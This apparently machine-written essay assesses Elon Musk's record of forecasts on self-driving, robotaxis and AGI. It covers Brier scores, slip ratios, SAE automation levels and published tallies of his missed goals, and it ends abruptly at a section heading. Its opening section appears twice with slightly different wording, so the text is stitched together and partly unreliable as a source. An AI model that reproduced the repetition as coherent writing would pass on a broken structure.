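# Elon Musk's predictions about AI: the record and what it implies

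## Musk's forecasts and how a forecast is scored

Elon Musk runs Tesla, which makes electric cars, and SpaceX, which launches rockets and operates the Starlink satellite network. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, the AI laboratory that later released ChatGPT. He fell out with Google co-founder Larry Page that year after recruiting one of Google's top AI researchers to OpenAI, as Small recounts in *Larry Page Reportedly Gave This Two-Word Prediction About the Future of AI* (2026). He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and in 2023 founded a competitor, xAI, which makes the Grok models. SpaceX absorbed xAI in 2026, and some recent reports call the AI business SpaceXAI.

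Over these years Musk has predicted dates for three kinds of events: Tesla's cars driving themselves with nobody watching the road; Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, going into production and doing useful work; and AI becoming smarter than any human.

He also warns about the last of these while trying to bring it about. In October 2026 he wrote on X that super-persuasive superintelligences would overwhelm many people and that "I might be one of them". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) set this remark beside his own work at xAI. His warnings and his reasons for building AI both rest partly on beliefs about what is coming and how soon, so his record with dates has some bearing on each. According to The Independent, he told Tesla staff, "My predictions have a pretty good track record." Whether he is right depends a good deal on how one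 scores his forecasts.

### Forecasts, targets and promises

Musk makes forecasts, which are statements of what he expects to happen, but he also sets targets to aim at and makes promises that commit him to deliver. He sometimes does all three in the same statement.

In April 2019 Musk said "I feel very confident predicting" that Tesla would have robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers under automated control, the following year (SouthGATV, *Elon Musk sets bold goals. But has he delivered?*). Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020, so his forecast was wrong, and it scores worse than if he had said "maybe" because he expressed high confidence.

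On an earnings call in July 2025, Musk said he thought Tesla would "probably" offer automated rides to half the population of the United States by the end of that year, then added, "That's at least our goal subject to regulatory approvals." A manager who wants his engineers to hurry may sensibly set a goal they have one chance in three of meeting, and if they miss it, he has not necessarily believed anything false. *Technopuff of Broken Promises*, a critical post on the blog flyingpenguin, lists the prediction as failed and leaves out the part about a goal. That verdict seems fair to me only because Musk said "probably", which made his statement a forecast as well as a goal.

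## Musk's forecasts and how a forecast is scored

Elon Musk runs the electric car maker Tesla and the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. He fell out with Google co-founder Larry Page that year after recruiting one of Google's top AI researchers for OpenAI, as Small recounts in *Larry Page Reportedly Gave This Two-Word Prediction About the Future of AI* (2026). Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. xAI makes the Grok models. SpaceX absorbed it in 2026, and some recent reports call the AI business SpaceXAI.

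Over these years Musk has predicted dates for three kinds of events: Tesla's cars driving themselves with nobody watching the road, its humanoid robot Optimus going into production and doing useful work, and AI becoming smarter than any human.

He also warns about AI of that kind while trying to build it. In October 2026 he wrote on X that super-persuasive superintelligences would overwhelm many people and that "I might be one of them". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) mentioned the remark alongside his work at xAI. His warnings and his reasons for building AI both rest partly on beliefs about what is coming and how soon, so his record with dates has some bearing on each. According to The Independent, he told Tesla staff, "My predictions have a pretty good track record." Whether he is right depends a good deal on how one scores his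 predictions.

### Forecasts, targets and promises

A forecast states what the speaker expects to happen, a target states what he aims for, and a promise commits him to deliver. Musk makes all three, sometimes in the same statement.

In April 2019 Musk said "I feel very confident predicting" that Tesla would have robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers under automated control) the following year, as SouthGATV's *Elon Musk sets bold goals. But has he delivered?* quoted at the time. This forecast includes a level of confidence. Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020, so he was wrong, and his confidence made the error larger than if he had said "maybe".

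On an earnings call in July 2025, Musk said Tesla would "probably" offer automated rides to half the population of the United States by the end of that year, then added, "That's at least our goal subject to regulatory approvals." A manager who wants his engineers to hurry may sensibly set a goal they have one chance in three of meeting, and if they miss it, he has not necessarily believed anything false. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Technopuff of Broken Promises*, lists the item as failed and omits the part about a goal. That verdict is right only because Musk also said "probably", which is how people talk when they are forecasting.

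Musk made a promise in January 2025 when he said Tesla would be "launching unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June". Tesla decides what it launches, so keeping such a promise shows little foresight, and failing to keep it breaks his word whatever odds he privately gave. Customers can lose out when he breaks a promise. In 2023 he said that Teslas with an older computer, Hardware 3, would get self-driving capability, but in April 2026 he conceded that they could not run the software, according to 陈 (2026), in *马斯克，十五年画了600多张“饼”，实现不到三分之一*.

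*How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, by Greenberg and M., cites a 2024 post in which Musk said that he generally aims for the 50th-percentile date, so that half of his predictions should come late and half early. His statement is a checkable claim about probability, which makes it harder to excuse all the missed dates as targets set to motivate staff or please investors.

### What would count as self-driving, or as general intelligence

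Scoring a forecast also requires agreement on what event it predicts. For cars, the usual terms come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Smith, who served on the committee responsible for SAE's scale, lists its six levels in *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*: no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5).

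SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels of driving automation. At Level 1, a feature controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, it controls both, but the driver still watches the road and steps in immediately when needed. From Level 3 up, the system does all of the driving. A Level 3 system may still prompt a human to take over. A Level 4 system must drive without human help, but only within set limits, such as good weather or a geofence (a mapped boundary outside which the service does not operate). A Level 5 system has no such limits.

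The most important distinction for Musk's forecasts is between Level 2, where a human is still responsible for watching the road, and Level 3, where unsupervised driving begins. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The product Tesla sells to car owners as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a Level 2 system, although "Full Self-Driving" suggests a higher level.

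EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* explains that the levels apply to a feature in a defined operating domain, so the same Tesla could drive at Level 4 inside a geofence in Austin and at Level 2 everywhere else. In July 2023 Musk forecast "maybe what you would call four or five" by the end of the year. A few driverless cars in one district of one city would satisfy the "four", but for the "five" Tesla would need a car that can drive anywhere a person can.

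No scale for AI is as widely accepted. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on which humans, which tasks and what counts as "nearly all". Musk has used several tests. In April 2024 he spoke of AI "smarter than any one human", and in August 2026 of AI that can do anything digital at a superhuman level. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes both. Even "smarter than any one human" is ambiguous, because it is unclear whether a system would pass if it had a wider range of skills than any single person but still lost to the best specialist in most fields.

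On 22 November 2026 Musk declared on X that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, produced with the AI Claude. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that Musk named neither a model nor a test. The AI scientist Yann LeCun replied that Level 5 self-driving still did not exist. The two men were using different tests, and Musk had not fixed anything beforehand that could settle which was right.

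### The scoring tools

A resolution criterion is the test, fixed in advance, that decides whether a forecast came true. Without one, scorers tend to judge according to their sympathies. Tesla started a paid service in Austin on 22 June 2025, within the month Musk had named, but a safety monitor, an employee who could stop the car, sat in the front passenger seat. Someone whose criterion is a launch in June will call this a success. The flyingpenguin post calls it a failure: "Unsupervised was the claim. Supervision was the product." The second reading fits Musk's wording better, since "unsupervised" was the only part of the announcement that would have been new.

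The slip ratio measures how late an event was, which a yes-or-no score does not. It is the actual time from the forecast to the event, divided by the time forecast. Musk's robotaxi forecast of April 2019 allowed a little over 20 months. Tesla carried its first paying passengers about 74 months after the forecast, which gives a slip ratio of about 3.6 if rides with a safety monitor count. Musk had also spoken of more than a million such cars. That had not happened by December 2026, when the ratio for that part of the forecast was about 4.5 and still rising.

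The slip rate applies to forecasts that someone keeps renewing, and measures how many years the target date moves later per calendar year. A rate of 0 means the date has not moved, and a rate of 1 means the event is no nearer than when it was first forecast. In April 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he expected it by the end of 2026. The date moved one year in about 1.75 years, a slip rate of roughly 0.6, so by his own forecasts the event was getting closer, but by less than half a year per calendar year. Marcus treats Musk's August 2026 forecast, for the end of 2027, as the old one with a later date, which would raise the rate to about 0.8. However, that forecast was for a superhuman level at "anything digital", which is not quite the same event, so some of the apparent slip may reflect a change in what Musk was forecasting.

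Calibration is the match between how sure a forecaster says he is and how often he is right. Of the things he calls 90% likely, about 90% should happen. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, puts a number on a set of forecasts by averaging the squared gap between each stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

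A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions, gives each a 95% chance, and one comes true. (The numbers are illustrative, since Musk rarely states a probability.) Each of the nine misses adds 0.95², or 0.9025, to the total, and the hit adds 0.05², or 0.0025. The average is 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1. If the forecaster had said 50% every time, the score would have been 0.25, and at 10% it would have been 0.09. The forecaster doesn't know which prediction will come true in any of these cases, so the scores differ only because of the confidence claimed.

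This is why it matters how confident we take Musk to be. In February 2019 he called one self-driving forecast certain and "not a question mark". If we treat all his forecasts as similarly confident, at 95%, the 43 that Greenberg and M. collected would score about 0.76. They score 0.25 if we instead apply his 50th-percentile remark and treat each as a 50% forecast. Further misses would then show up in his calibration but would not worsen that score.

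### What the existing tallies find

The New York Times published the largest count, *NYT Analysis*, in June 2026. Grind, Ewing and colleagues searched more than 69,000 posts and public comments for what Musk had said about his companies over 15 years. They found 602 business goals with a deadline, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk set 602 business goals in 15 years*. Musk met 19% of them on time. Another 35% were met late or not at all, 33% could not be verified, and 13% were not yet due.

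Without the last two groups, the on-time share is 19 out of 54, or 35%. But a third of the goals are unverifiable. Counting them all as failures gives 22%, and counting them all as successes gives 60%. The second assumption is implausibly generous, but the width of the range is a reason not to rely on "fewer than one in five", the figure near the top of The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's missed goal habit is only getting worse*. 陈's account of the same analysis says 30% of goals were met within the deadline, and neither article explains the discrepancy. The 30% may include goals met up to a year late, a measure that both articles use for SpaceX.

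Musk's success rate has fallen from nearly three-quarters of the goals he set in 2015 to fewer than half of those he set in 2020, though the 2015 figure rests on only 13 goals. FlowingData's *Elon Musk's promise achievement rate over the years* (2026) reports that the number of goals he achieves per year has changed little over the past five years, while the number he announces has grown.

The Times count is of limited help in assessing Musk's forecasts about AI in general. The reporters used X posts and 19 Tesla investor calls but left out podcasts and other interviews, where Musk often talks about the future of AI. They also counted only goals for his companies, which excludes predictions such as "AI will be smarter than any human."

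Greenberg and M., who write for the reasoning-skills website Clearer Thinking, covered a broader range of subjects with a much smaller sample. They searched X for words such as "predict" and "will", searched news stories, and asked an AI research tool for predictions without regard to whether they came true. They kept the predictions whose explicit or implied deadline had passed. Seven of the 43 (16%) came true on time. Only one of the 43 was about AI, and it failed.

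MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* is a self-described satirical website, though its editors link to sources and give deadlines. On 25 October 2026 it listed 94 predictions under the headline "24% accuracy": 8 successes, 14 late, 5 partial, 46 failed and 21 pending. The site counts a success as 100%, a late success as 50% and a failure as 0%, but its home page doesn't state a weight for partial results. If those also count as half, the total is 17.5 points out of 73 resolved predictions, which matches the 24%. If only predictions that came true by their deadline count, the figure is 8 out of 73, or 11%.

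| Tally | Statements counted | Resolved | On time, of those resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grind and colleagues | 602 company goals | about 325 | 35% |
| Greenberg and M. | 43 dated predictions | 43 | 16% |
| MuskOmeter | 94 predictions | 73 | 11% |

MuskOmeter's average "Elon Time" multiplier is more misleading than its accuracy figure. The multiplier is 2, meaning that late things take about twice as long as Musk said. But this slip ratio covers only the 14 predictions that came true late. The 46 that have not come true have no final ratio yet, so anyone who doubles Musk's timelines will still expect many things far too early.

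The same numbers allow a rough test of a defence Musk offered in 2019: "Sometimes I'm not on time," he said, "But I get it done". Of the 60 predictions that MuskOmeter lists as late or failed, 14 have since come true. Others may still come true, especially those whose deadlines passed recently.

### Striking claims and repeated claims

Each of these tallies depends on which predictions it includes, and people remember bold claims better than dull ones. MuskOmeter takes suggestions from visitors. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the "loudest" predictions about AI, and of the five it had settled by August 2026, Musk's among them, one came true. Fact-checkers are selective too, because they pick statements that look doubtful. PolitiFact's *Elon Musk* page had ten checks of his factual claims, nine rated False and one "Pants on Fire", but that doesn't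 mean he never says anything true.

Greenberg and M. acknowledge that journalists may report Musk's misses and ignore his hits, so they published a preliminary version and let readers send in predictions they had overlooked. Thousands of people saw it, and the result barely changed. For Musk to reach the 50% he says he aims for, they would have to have missed 29 predictions that came true on time and none that failed, which seems very unlikely. Their method still biases the result against him somewhat, because they left out trivial predictions and those he could easily make true himself.

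Sometimes the scorer supplies the deadline. In March 2026 Musk posted that Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI. MuskOmeter lists this with the deadline "End of 2026 (implied)", though the quoted words contain no date. If the year ends without AGI from Tesla, the miss will be due to the deadline MuskOmeter's editors added at least as much as to Musk's forecast.

Greenberg and M. point out that a hit rate of 16% might be respectable for very hard questions and dreadful for easy ones. The best way to account for difficulty is to compare Musk with other people answering the same question at the same time. The forecasting platform Metaculus set up a page for this purpose, *Elon Musk*, which put his public predictions next to its users' forecasts on 31 questions.

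The remaining question is how to count repeated forecasts. More than 60 of the 602 goals in the Times count concern self-driving and robotaxis. If Musk says ten times that cars will soon drive themselves, and they do not, that could count as ten errors or one.

Whether a repeated forecast counts as a new error depends on whether he had learned anything in between. In October 2016 and again in April 2017, Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. Both statements predicted the same event by the same deadline, so it is reasonable to count one error. In February 2018, after the deadline had passed, he said the drive would happen within six months at most. That is a second error, and arguably a worse one, because by then he had his own failed forecast to learn from. The automated tracker described in Elonalysis' *Methodology* instead links restated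 claims to the original without counting them again, and it has a separate verdict, "Moved Goalposts", for those restated with different terms. This keeps one favourite subject from dominating the total, though a simple count of the linked claims would not show how often he ignored the evidence.

Repeated misses are not independent, even when they are separate errors. Ten misses on self-driving may all come from one mistaken belief about how hard driving is, and they reveal much less about Musk's judgement of rockets or language models than ten misses on ten subjects would. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood similarly argue that an election forecaster's measured accuracy is partly luck and means little until there are enough outcomes.

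How much repetition weakens the case against Musk's claim to be right half the time depends on how many of the predictions are independent. If all 43 were independent and each had an even chance of being right, the probability of seven or fewer hits would be less than five in a million. If only 15 were independent, with two hits, the probability of a result that bad would be about 1 in 270. With ten predictions and two hits, it would be about 1 in 18, and the record would no longer be strong evidence against his claim because bad luck could explain it.

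## Full self-driving deadlines, 2013 to 2024

Musk has predicted dates for self-driving since at least 2013, but he has used the term for several different achievements. The easiest is a car that steers itself for most of its miles while a driver watches. Harder ones are a drive across the United States with nobody touching the controls, a car that is "feature complete", and a car that is safer than a human driver. The hardest are a car whose owner can sleep during the trip and a fleet of a million such cars working as taxis.

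### Most miles, with a driver watching

In September 2013, Musk said Tesla "should be able to do 90 percent of miles driven within three years" and added, "It's not speculation" (Ackerman, *Tesla Working Towards 90 Percent Autonomous Car Within Three Years*). He said the last few percent would be "incredibly hard", and The Detroit Bureau reported that he called a completely autonomous car "a bridge too far".

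In June 2014 Musk was confident that within a year a driver could go from highway on-ramp to exit without touching the controls. By October he was saying that a Tesla "next year will probably be 90-percent capable of autopilot", and he also said "For sure highway travel" (Ackerman, *Musk Promises 90% Autopilot for Teslas in 2015, Doesn't Say How*).

Tesla released Autosteer, which steers the car along its lane, in October 2015. The June forecast failed because Autosteer came about four months late and, as Fortune (2015) noted, still required drivers to hold the wheel.

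The October forecast is harder to judge because it depends on what "autopilot" means. Musk had compared it to the autopilot in an aircraft, "where there is still an expectation that there will be a pilot", according to Business Insider. On that definition he was right about highways, and on time, and he had said "for sure", so he deserves full credit. If "autopilot" means that the car drives alone, the forecast was a miss. The 90% figure is more doubtful, because Musk never specified whose miles he was counting. It might have been possible for someone with a long motorway commute, but not for someone who drove mainly on city streets.

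### The coast-to-coast drive

On a conference call on 19 October 2016, Musk announced a goal of having a Tesla drive itself from Los Angeles to Times Square by the end of 2017, without anyone having to touch the controls or even plug in the charger, according to Brown (2021) in *Hands at 10 and 2*. He said he felt "pretty good" about the goal, which makes it a forecast as well as a target. It is the easiest of his driving forecasts to score because it has a clear yes-or-no outcome.

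Musk repeated the prediction at the TED conference in April 2017. He said the drive was "still on track" for November or December, and that he was "fairly confident" the car could cope if someone changed the route on the day of the drive, for example to Seattle–Florida (Bronner, 2017, *Watch and Read the Transcript of Elon Musk’s ‘Boring’ TED Talk*). That would require a general ability to drive on highways, whereas engineers can prepare a car for one fixed route.

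On an earnings call in February 2018, Musk admitted that he had "missed the mark". Green Car Reports quoted him as saying that Tesla had been preoccupied with producing the Model 3, and that it could have made the drive only with specialised code that worked on one route. He deserves credit for not staging the trip that way, but the need for such code also means that the flexible system he had described at TED did not exist.

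Musk's new estimate for the coast-to-coast drive was "three months, six months at the outside". Jalopnik's *Tesla Thinks It Can Do A Coast-To-Coast Autonomous Drive* compared this with a post from a year earlier, in which he wrote "3 months maybe, 6 months definitely". Tesla still called the drive "upcoming" in its letter to shareholders that week, Digital Trends reported. The drive had not taken place by the end of August 2018.

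### "Feature complete" and safer than a human

On a podcast in February 2019, Musk predicted that Tesla's full self-driving software would be "feature complete" by the end of that year. Software developers use the term for a program that has all its planned functions, even if they do not yet work reliably. Musk's test was stricter, since the car would have to find its owner in a parking lot and drive to the destination "without an intervention". He called this forecast certain and "not a question mark". He also expected the car to be safe without human observation before the end of 2020, though he called the last steps "extremely difficult", according to Auto Express' *Tesla drivers will be able to fall asleep behind the wheel*.

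By October 2019, Musk was less confident and had scaled back his forecast, though he kept the same date. Inverse quoted him as saying "it's not for sure" and speaking of "at least an early access release", which would go to a small group of testers. At the end of 2019, Tesla had no car that could make such trips unaided.

In July 2020 Musk said he remained confident that Tesla would have "the basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year". Most listeners would have understood "level five" to mean a car that could drive anywhere by itself, and on that reading the forecast failed. He may have meant only that the car would have every function it needed, even if it still made mistakes that a person had to catch. Such a car is at Level 2 on the SAE scale, and the supervised beta software Tesla later gave to selected owners might nearly satisfy this weaker forecast.

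In December 2015, Musk told Korosec that Tesla would have "complete autonomy in approximately two years" (*Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, 2015). He meant Level 4 on the scale US regulators then used, at which the car performs all safety-critical driving for an entire trip. He added that the car must be less likely than a person to have an accident, which is the clearest safety test he gave. He thought regulators would need another year to approve it, and five or more in some places. Because he predicted the technology's arrival separately from its approval, slow regulation does not excuse the missed deadline.

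In the same interview he said the work would take "thousands of people for two years". Tesla had about 50 people on Autopilot software and 100 on its hardware, according to Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk drops his prediction of full autonomous driving* (2015). Tesla was hiring, and its supplier Mobileye had hundreds of engineers. Even so, two years looks short by Musk's own estimate of the labour.

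Musk repeated the safety forecast in January 2021, saying he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. In March 2021 Car and Driver reported that Tesla had told California's motor vehicle department that its Full Self-Driving software could not drive autonomously. In April 2022 Musk again expected the system to match or exceed humans within the year. In July 2023 he forecast "better than human by the end of this year" but added, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

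A proper test of these forecasts would require the accident rate of Teslas driving with nobody ready to intervene. Accident figures for supervised cars aren't enough, because they measure the software together with a driver who catches some of its mistakes. But Tesla still told its customers to watch the road at the end of 2021, 2022 and 2023, and it is hard to see why it would have kept that rule everywhere if it had good evidence that the car was safer alone.

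### Sleeping until arrival, and a million robotaxis

Whether a passenger can sleep during the trip is a better test of full self-driving than most, because nobody can supervise a car while asleep. In October 2014 Musk told Bloomberg Television that "maybe five or six years from now" people would be able to get in, go to sleep and wake up at their destination. He expected regulators to take another two to three years, HuffPost reported, which gives 2023 at the latest. At TED in 2017 he thought the technology was "about two years" away.

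The 2014 forecast shows that Musk's errors about self-driving were not limited to the short term. In most of his failed forecasts on driving, he gave himself only a year or two. In this one he allowed nine years for the technology and the approvals together, and said "maybe", but the forecast still failed.

The 2014 forecast was, however, less wrong than those that followed. In April 2026 Musk was still "just guessing" that customers would get unsupervised driving in the fourth quarter of that year, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026). By then about 11.5 years had passed since the 2014 forecast. If that forecast is read as five and a half years for the technology, its slip ratio was at least 2.1, compared with at least 5.2 for the two-year forecast of December 2015.

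Musk's most ambitious forecast came in April 2019, when he said, "Next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road," though he acknowledged that regulators would not have approved them everywhere. Owners would supply the cars by lending them to a shared fleet, a plan he had described at TED as "100 percent what will occur". In October 2019 he said a "flipping of the switch" would turn ordinary Teslas into robotaxis, and he expected this to produce the largest step increase in asset value in history, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla On Track To Release “Feature Complete” Full Self Driving Solution* (2019).

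The figure of a million cars was less absurd than it sounds, because Tesla could plausibly have that many on the road and, according to Musk, they lacked only software. In April 2020 he said the functionality was "still looking good for this year" and that regulatory approval was "the big unknown". A million cars carrying passengers would have been a clear success, and a million that were technically able to do so but awaiting permission would have been a partial one, but Tesla had neither at the end of 2020.

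### Thirteen forecasts

| Said | What would have counted as success | Stated confidence | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2013 | 90% of miles automated | "should be able to" | Sept 2016 | Partial: supervised, mainly highways |
| Oct 2014 | Autopilot on highways | "for sure" | End of 2015 | Met, with a driver watching |
| Oct 2014 | Sleeping until arrival | "maybe" | 2020; 2023 with approval | Missed |
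| Dec 2015 | Whole trips, with fewer accidents than a person | "I think" | Dec 2017 | Missed |
| Oct 2016 | Los Angeles to New York, no touch | "pretty good" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Apr 2017 | Sleeping until arrival | "I think" | About Apr 2019 | Missed |
| Feb 2018 | Coast to coast, no touch | "probably"; six months "at the outside" | Aug 2018 | Missed |
| Feb 2019 | Parking lot to destination, no intervention | "not a question mark" | End of 2019 | Missed |
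| Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | "for sure" | End of 2020 | Missed |
| July 2020 | Basic functions of Level 5 | "confident" | End of 2020 | Missed, unless "basic" allows supervision |
| Jan 2021 | More reliable than a human | "highly confident" | End of 2021 | Missed |
| Aug 2022 | Self-driving in wide US release | "trying to" | End of 2022 | Met for a supervised beta |
| July 2023 | Better than a human | "I may be wrong" | End of 2023 | Missed |

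The August 2022 forecast is the other hard case. Musk said he was trying to have self-driving "in wide release at least in the U.S." by the end of the year. In November, Tesla opened the beta version of Full Self-Driving to every owner in North America who had paid for it. Until then, owners had also needed a high safety score, which Tesla calculated from their driving. The driver still had to supervise the car. The fairest reading seems to be that Musk set a target for releasing this product and met it, since "wide release" is how people talk about a product and Tesla already had Full Self-Driving in limited testing. One could object that a supervised car isn't self-driving.

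Both clear successes were forecasts about driving that a human supervises. Musk's stated confidence didn't indicate which forecasts would come true, since he said "for sure" about both a 2015 forecast that succeeded and the million robotaxis, which failed. He expressed the most certainty between 2019 and 2021. His hedged forecast of July 2023 was better calibrated but no more accurate.

### A horizon that stopped shrinking

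At Stanford University in October 2015, Musk proposed a test of progress in AI, saying that if your predictions come closer each year, the technology is accelerating. He applied it to autonomous driving, saying that three years earlier he had thought it was ten years away, two years earlier five, and now three or less, according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Elon Musk’s Vision for the Future* (2015). His memory was slightly off, since he had said five or six years twelve months before. Two months later he told Korosec it was two years away.

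Musk's estimate of the time left until full self-driving fell from ten years in 2012 to two at the end of 2015. It stayed near two years until the spring of 2017, and was between one and two years for most of 2018 and 2019. From 2020 on it stayed below one year, because he nearly always said "this year".

Musk's earlier forecasts were more accurate than his later ones. Ten years from 2012 gives 2022, which was too early, but by much less than the 2017 date he had reached by December 2015. By his test, the steep fall in his estimates meant that the technology was accelerating. But the test measures changes in the forecaster's opinion, so it measures progress only if that opinion tracks progress.

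In December 2015 Musk's target date was December 2017, and in July 2023 it was December 2023. It moved six years in about 7.6 years:

$$\text{slip rate} = \frac{2023.97 - 2017.97}{2023.55 - 2015.97} \approx 0.8$$

The forecasts at the two ends of the period are similar enough to compare, since both were for a car that drives better than a person. A slip rate of 0.8 suggests that the event was getting nearer by about ten weeks a year. But this is partly because Musk made the forecasts at different times of year. When someone always says "by the end of this year", the horizon is eleven months in January and five in July. Comparing forecasts from the same month avoids the problem. Between July 2020 and July 2023, the target moved three years, from the end of 2020 to the end of 2023, so the slip rate was 1.

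How much a listener should learn from Musk saying "this year" depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely he is to say it when it is true than when it is false. From 2019 to 2023 he made some version of the forecast every year, and every year it was false. If he says "this year" whether or not it is true, the ratio is about 1, and someone who thought there was a 10% chance before he spoke should still think 10% afterwards. If another forecaster says "this year" whenever it is true, but in only one in ten of the years when it is false, the ratio is 10, and the same listener should move from 10% to about 53%.

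Likewise, Musk would gain little credit for timing if one of these annual forecasts came true, since anyone who predicts an event every year until it happens will be right once.

### Cameras, and the last fraction of reliability

Tesla relies on cameras and neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Many competitors also use lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Cameras don't measure distance directly, so the network has to estimate it from the images.

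Musk's argument for cameras is that people drive with their eyes and that road systems suit drivers who can see. He said at TED, "Once you solve cameras or vision, then autonomy is solved," and claimed that a car could be superhuman "with just cameras". In February 2018, when he still planned to combine cameras with radar, he called lidar a "crutch" that would leave competitors with expensive and ugly cars. He conceded that he might be wrong and "look like a fool", but said he was "quite certain" that he was not, according to Green Car Reports.

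Besides the comparison with human eyes, a good argument for using only cameras is that they are cheap enough to put in every car, and a large fleet encounters more of the unusual situations from which a network has to learn. The argument for lidar is that it measures distance directly, while software has to infer distance from camera images, so lidar can catch some of the cameras' errors. Musk's missed deadlines do not show which argument is stronger, because a car with lidar would also have had to deal with rare events.

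Musk understood that rare events were the problem. In 2015 he dismissed a rival's homemade system, saying that 2,000 lines of code would not cover "the 8 billion corner cases of earth" (situations outside the normal range). Korosec explained that recognising stop signs and pedestrians is relatively easy, but anticipating unpredictable drivers, roads and conditions is harder.

At TED he also explained that 99.9% isn't good enough because nobody should sleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand. He suggested that people might accept a car that was unlikely to crash in "a hundred lifetimes". A person who makes two trips a day for 60 years makes 43,800 trips, so a hundred lifetimes is about 4.4 million trips. At one crash per thousand trips, that person would crash about every 16 months.

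How far apart these two cars are depends on how hard each improvement is. Ackerman suggested in 2013 that going from 90% to 95% might take as much effort as reaching 90% in the first place. Suppose, then, that every halving of the failure rate takes equal effort. The number of halvings from 90% to 99.9%, and from there to one failure in 4.4 million trips, is

$$\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.001}\approx 6.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2\frac{4{,}400{,}000}{1{,}000}\approx 12.1$$

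On this assumption, a car that completes 99.9% of its trips safely is only about a third of the way from 90% to the standard Musk set, though it would still impress passengers. Each halving could take less effort than assumed if more data and larger networks help with many rare events at once, or more effort because the rarest events supply the fewest examples.

Rare failures are also slow to measure. A person who drives 40 miles a day will see a failure that occurs every 100,000 miles once in nearly seven years, on average. To show with 95% confidence that serious failures occur less than once in 10 million miles, a fleet must drive about 30 million miles without one. Some of that evidence no longer applies after a major software change. In January 2026, Musk said that Tesla needed 10 billion miles of data, according to Electrek.

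### The hardware claim and its withdrawal

On the day he announced the coast-to-coast drive, Musk also said on the call that all Tesla vehicles "exiting the factory have the hardware necessary for Level 5 autonomy," according to Brown. Tesla's blog post, reprinted in Teslarati's *Next-gen Tesla Autopilot will be fully self-driving, hardware on new production cars*, claimed the hardware was sufficient to drive at a safety level "substantially greater than that of a human driver". The new equipment included eight cameras.

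Nobody could have known in 2016 how much computing a self-driving car would need, because that depended on software that did not exist yet. Musk was stating a forecast as fact. Customers paid an extra $8,000 for full autonomy, according to GeekWire's *Tesla autonomy*. Tesla's website gave no definite timetable for the feature, though Musk was promising a demonstration by the end of the following year. CleanTechnica reported that by late 2019 Tesla had deferred nearly $500 million in revenue from Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which it expected to recognise gradually.

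Tesla equipped its cars with a newer computer and camera set, Hardware 3, from early 2019 to early 2023. Musk was still saying in 2023 that these cars would get self-driving. He dropped the claim on the April 2026 earnings call: "Hardware 3 simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD." Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) quoted him as saying, "I wish it were otherwise." He explained that Hardware 4 has eight times Hardware 3's memory bandwidth, the rate at which a computer can move data in and out of memory (Quartz, 2026). About 4 million cars would need new parts.

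The 2016 claim fails even if it concerned only the sensors and Tesla always expected to replace the computers, because Musk said in 2026 that the Hardware 3 cars need new cameras as well as new computers. That narrower reading is consistent with Inverse's description of Tesla's plan for the 2016 cars as a series of software and computer upgrades. Someone may eventually write software efficient enough for the old equipment. Musk had every reason to hope so, since replacing the equipment is expensive for Tesla, and this makes his admission easier to believe than most of his statements about self-driving.

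In July 2026 the analyst Will Stein asked Musk whether it was "still the plan" to upgrade Hardware 3 cars. Musk mentioned several options and timelines but committed to none, according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026).

The admission also changes how to read the forecasts made between 2019 and 2022. The million robotaxis Musk predicted for 2020 were to be customers' cars, which had Hardware 3 or something older. If he is right about that hardware now, those cars could not have become robotaxis even with regulators' approval and finished software. The problem would then go beyond lateness, the usual complaint about Musk, and beyond the regulators he blamed in advance for any delay.

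## Robotaxi forecasts and the service running in 2026

In October 2024, Musk began naming places as well as dates in his self-driving forecasts, which made them easier to check. That month he said Tesla expected to start "fully autonomous, unsupervised FSD [Full Self-Driving] in Texas and California next year". He also expected Tesla to be producing the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, in 2026, though he admitted, "I tend to be a little optimistic with time frames".

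### A launch on time, with monitors

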